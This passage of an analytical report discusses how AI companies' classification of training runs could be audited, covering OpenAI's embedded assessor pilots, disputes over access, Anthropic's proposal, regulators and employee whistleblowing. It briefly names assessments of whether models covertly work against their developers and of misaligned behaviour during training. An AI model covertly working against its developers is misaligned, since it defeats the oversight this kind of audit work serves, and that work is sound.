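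In-house auditors can see sensitive records without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. A fully outsourced audit looks more independent, but the company must share more secrets with people who know its systems less well. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. To audit how runs are classified, the best-qualified recruits probably come from the training teams, since they know what each label can be used to hide. They would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had helped design.

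Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. The paper puts the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so three models could come out between two audits. Some organisations use a quicker review for emerging risks, but it takes six to eight weeks, about half the length of a three-month training run. Automated auditing could be almost immediate and would suit the compute reconciliation well, but the auditing software would also need to be audited.

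Whatever the schedule, auditors need to read logs and talk to staff. With policy documents alone, they can confirm that a sensible rule exists but not that anyone follows it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management, but lets them choose who carries it out.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

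Outside assessors have less reason to protect the company. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. An embedded assessor works inside a company's offices and systems instead of testing a finished model from outside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

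| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Relevant code and data, RL results, intermediate checkpoints and approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
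| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems | Internal models and systems |

None of these assignments involves sampling exempt runs. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the largest RL run, which is probably the run least likely to have missed a review. thezvi observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closer to such a check in early 2027, when a planned second assessment would cover how test results inform decisions to release models.

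The pilot's terms would also make it hard to tell the public about a misclassified run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce controls its own report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model wrongly exempted as research is quite likely to be used only internally. But the full report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so somebody with authority over the company would see the finding. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

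Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain how the conditions limited their work. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

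*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but a wrong label on a finished run seldom helps an attacker, so there is less reason to wait.

### Was this employee-level access?

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms fell well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. She thinks employees help assessors find their blind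 spots.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's public promise.

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, called the access "deep" and said it covers the tools and models most important for checking safety claims.

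OpenAI is right that the field has no agreed standard, but Altman's promise didn't depend on one, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about what OpenAI promised. The pilots can still be useful, because a group that studies one RL run carefully may learn a lot about that run. OpenAI also had no legal duty to give outsiders access.

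*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in December that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't yet tell whose account of the scope is right. If Meinke's is, the assessment couldn't work as an audit of classification, because an auditor who sees only part of one model's training can't discover which other runs skipped review.

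Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It adds that many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Classifying training runs is one of those procedures, and testing the model won't reveal whether runs are classified correctly.

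### Assessors who check the company's practices

Anthropic's plan comes closer to what such an audit needs. As The Indian Express reports, Amodei proposed in September that embedded evaluators verify that a company follows its stated training and deployment practices, and that they report incidents. At Anthropic, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. With that access, an evaluator could pull the records of a week's exempt jobs from the scheduler and read the teams' messages about them. The final terms may grant less access than the plan does.

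METR has already tried assessing companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, including how they used and monitored AI internally. The developers could decide which non-public details METR disclosed. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Reviewing a sample of exempt runs would fit well into it.

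### Regulators

An outside assessor needs the company's consent, and the company can narrow the scope or end the arrangement, but a regulator with the right legal powers can compel access. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from a provider and to evaluate its models. Courts can also force companies to hand over records. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. These are allegations, but the case could reveal more about the company's internal decisions than the four assessors are allowed to publish.

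A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, so it can't replace regular inspection. Inspection requires expert staff, which a legal right to inspect doesn't supply, as San Onofre showed. Inspectors also need to know which systems exist. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share safety documents with government agencies before they start using a highly advanced system internally. Those documents would give inspectors an independent list of systems to compare with the company's own.

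### Employees who report misclassified runs

Employees may notice a false label on a run that audit sampling would miss. In a 2024 report on workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43% of the cases it studied and internal audit 14%. Fraud differs from mislabelling a training run, and the study included only discovered cases. Still, colleagues often know why a team chose a label, while auditors have to infer the reason from logs.

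OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes it difficult for employees to speak privately with assessors. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. The company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, but an engineer who wants to report that a manager falsely labeled a run would have to let the company know first. A better rule would let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence about possible breaches of safety procedures, and would guard against leaks by restricting what the assessor may publish.

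California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An administrator who sees a strange job on the cluster may not be covered. The law also focuses on catastrophic danger and breaches of the act, while a mislabelled run may look harmless to the person who finds it. A developer could promise the same protection to anyone who questions a run's classification. The person reporting a run would only need to give the auditors a reason to add it to their sample, not prove that it was dangerous.
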